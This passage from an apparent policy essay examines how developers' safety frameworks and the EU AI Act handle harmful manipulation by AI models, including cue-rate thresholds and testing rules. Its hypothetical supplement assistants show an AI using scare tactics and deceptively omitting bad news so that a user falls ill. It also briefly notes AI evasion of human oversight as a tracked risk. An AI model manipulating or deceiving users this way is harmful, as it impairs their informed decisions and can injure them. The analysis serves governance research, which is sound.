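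The most recent result is in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), which devotes about 15 pages to harmful manipulation. Its summary, which Mowshowitz quotes, lists three levels that Google could not rule out the model approaching without safeguards. These cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, and the ability to evade human oversight, but not manipulation.

Mowshowitz complains that the report often gives scores without enough context to interpret them. He also notes that developers increasingly run a variety of tests and then make an overall judgement, which he thinks works in a company with a strong safety culture but fails in one that only wants to look safe. That risk of failure is the best argument for a published limit, since a company can always read a profile of ten results favourably.

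### How other developers treat persuasion

The first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, rated persuasion on four levels from low to critical, and OpenAI published a rating of "medium" for GPT-4o. In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the categories it tracks. It said it would instead deal with the risk through its rules for how models behave, restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse, including covert influence operations.

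The revised framework tracked only severe risks that met several other conditions, including being measurable and causing harm that is immediate or cannot be remedied. Persuasion fits those conditions poorly because its effects are hard to measure and often build up slowly. Rules of conduct also have an advantage over Google's threshold because they apply even to failed attempts at manipulation. But the public lost a rating it could compare across models, and rules of conduct don't measure how often a model breaks them.

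Anthropic set no threshold for persuasion in its October 2024 safety policy because it considered the capability not yet well enough understood. In the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026, it instead tells the model not to influence people by exploiting psychological weaknesses or biases, which is a standard for process harm. Sharma and colleagues' study of Claude conversations is closer to monitoring for outcome harm, but it set no limit for release.

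xAI is closer to Google. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) includes harmful manipulation in its assessment of dangerous capabilities, alongside cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction. Developers therefore disagree about whether manipulation belongs in a release decision at all, and a buyer cannot assume that two models have passed the same test because both companies publish safety reports.

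### The EU's ban on harmful manipulation

Article 5 of the EU AI Act bans certain manipulative AI systems based on both the techniques they use and the consequences. The ban covers systems that use subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones, if three further conditions hold. The technique must have the aim or effect of materially distorting someone's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. It must lead to a decision that they would not otherwise have made. And it must cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, significant harm to that person or others.

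The table applies these conditions to the two supplement assistants from the beginning. One used scare tactics but sold nothing, and the other calmly left out the bad news.

| Condition | Most relevant evidence | Scare tactics | Calm omission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulative or deceptive technique | Process measure | Yes | Arguable, since every statement was true |
| Aims to distort behaviour, or does so | Instructions, and effects compared with an honest assistant | Probably, from its aim | Probably, from its effect |
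| A decision the person would not otherwise have made | Outcome measure with a baseline | No, for this user | Probably |
| Actual or likely significant harm | Outcome measure, or evidence of risk | Not to this user, though possibly to others | Yes, since the user fell ill |

No single score could show whether all four conditions in the table are met. A high cue rate would support the first but not the last, and a large change in opinion would be little help in judging whether the technique was deceptive. The law requires all four conditions, but an average of the two scores could be high even if one condition clearly failed.

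A separate ban covers systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities due to age, disability, or a specific social or economic situation. It also applies only when the system causes or is likely to cause significant harm. The kind of targeting that Williams and Carroll found could fall under this ban if one of those factors made the users susceptible.

The European Commission's 2025 guidelines list what to consider when deciding whether harm is significant:

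- how severe it is
- its context and any cumulative effects
- its scale and intensity
- how vulnerable the affected people are
- how long it lasts and whether it is reversible

The guidelines give these factors no numerical weights and call for a judgement in each case. A small loss to each of a million people could be significant, and so could the loss of one person's home. This flexibility suits a court, which can hear evidence about a particular victim. It is less helpful to a developer who wants to know before release whether an assistant is legal, especially because the maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

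The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary code that helps developers of the most capable models comply with the EU's AI Act. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have all signed it. Signatories must assess four systemic risks, including harmful manipulation, so OpenAI has to consider manipulation even though it removed persuasion from its own framework.

The Code addresses models that could help someone distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers. Signatories must define measurable risk levels based on a model's capabilities, and may also consider its propensities. A chatbot that guilt-trips one lonely user could break Article 5 while falling well outside the Code's definition. But that definition includes persuasion as well as deception, so a model exceptionally good at honest argument might count as a systemic risk.

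### A clear trigger and the information it discards

With a numerical limit, developers would know in advance what they must do, and a company under commercial pressure would find it harder to explain away a bad result. Neither Article 5 nor Google's threshold offers that much certainty. But a limit discards information. If regulators set the maximum cue rate at 10%, a model at 10.1% would fail along with one at 30%, while one at 9.9% would pass even if all its manipulative replies went to people deciding whether to stop taking their medicine.

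Regulators could reduce this loss by using the number to decide when to investigate, rather than to decide the outcome. If a model's cue rate were above 10%, its developer might have to publish a full profile, test the model on people and explain its decision to an outside reviewer. Since a false alarm would waste only some time and money, the limit could be fairly strict. Regulators would also need other triggers, such as reports of serious harm, because a model with a low cue rate could still be dangerous.

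A ban on release needs stronger evidence, because it denies people a useful product if the measure is wrong. A ban would be easier to justify for a narrow use, such as advice on prescribed medicines, where researchers can say which omissions are dangerous and check for them directly.

Any limit also needs rules about testing. Suppose a model's true cue rate is 11% and a test samples 1,000 independent replies. The measured rate has about a 15% chance of falling below a 10% limit. A developer who tested ten nearly identical versions would have about an 80% chance that at least one would pass, and could release that one without reducing manipulation. The regulator would therefore have to require developers to report every test, or choose the version and the scenarios itself.
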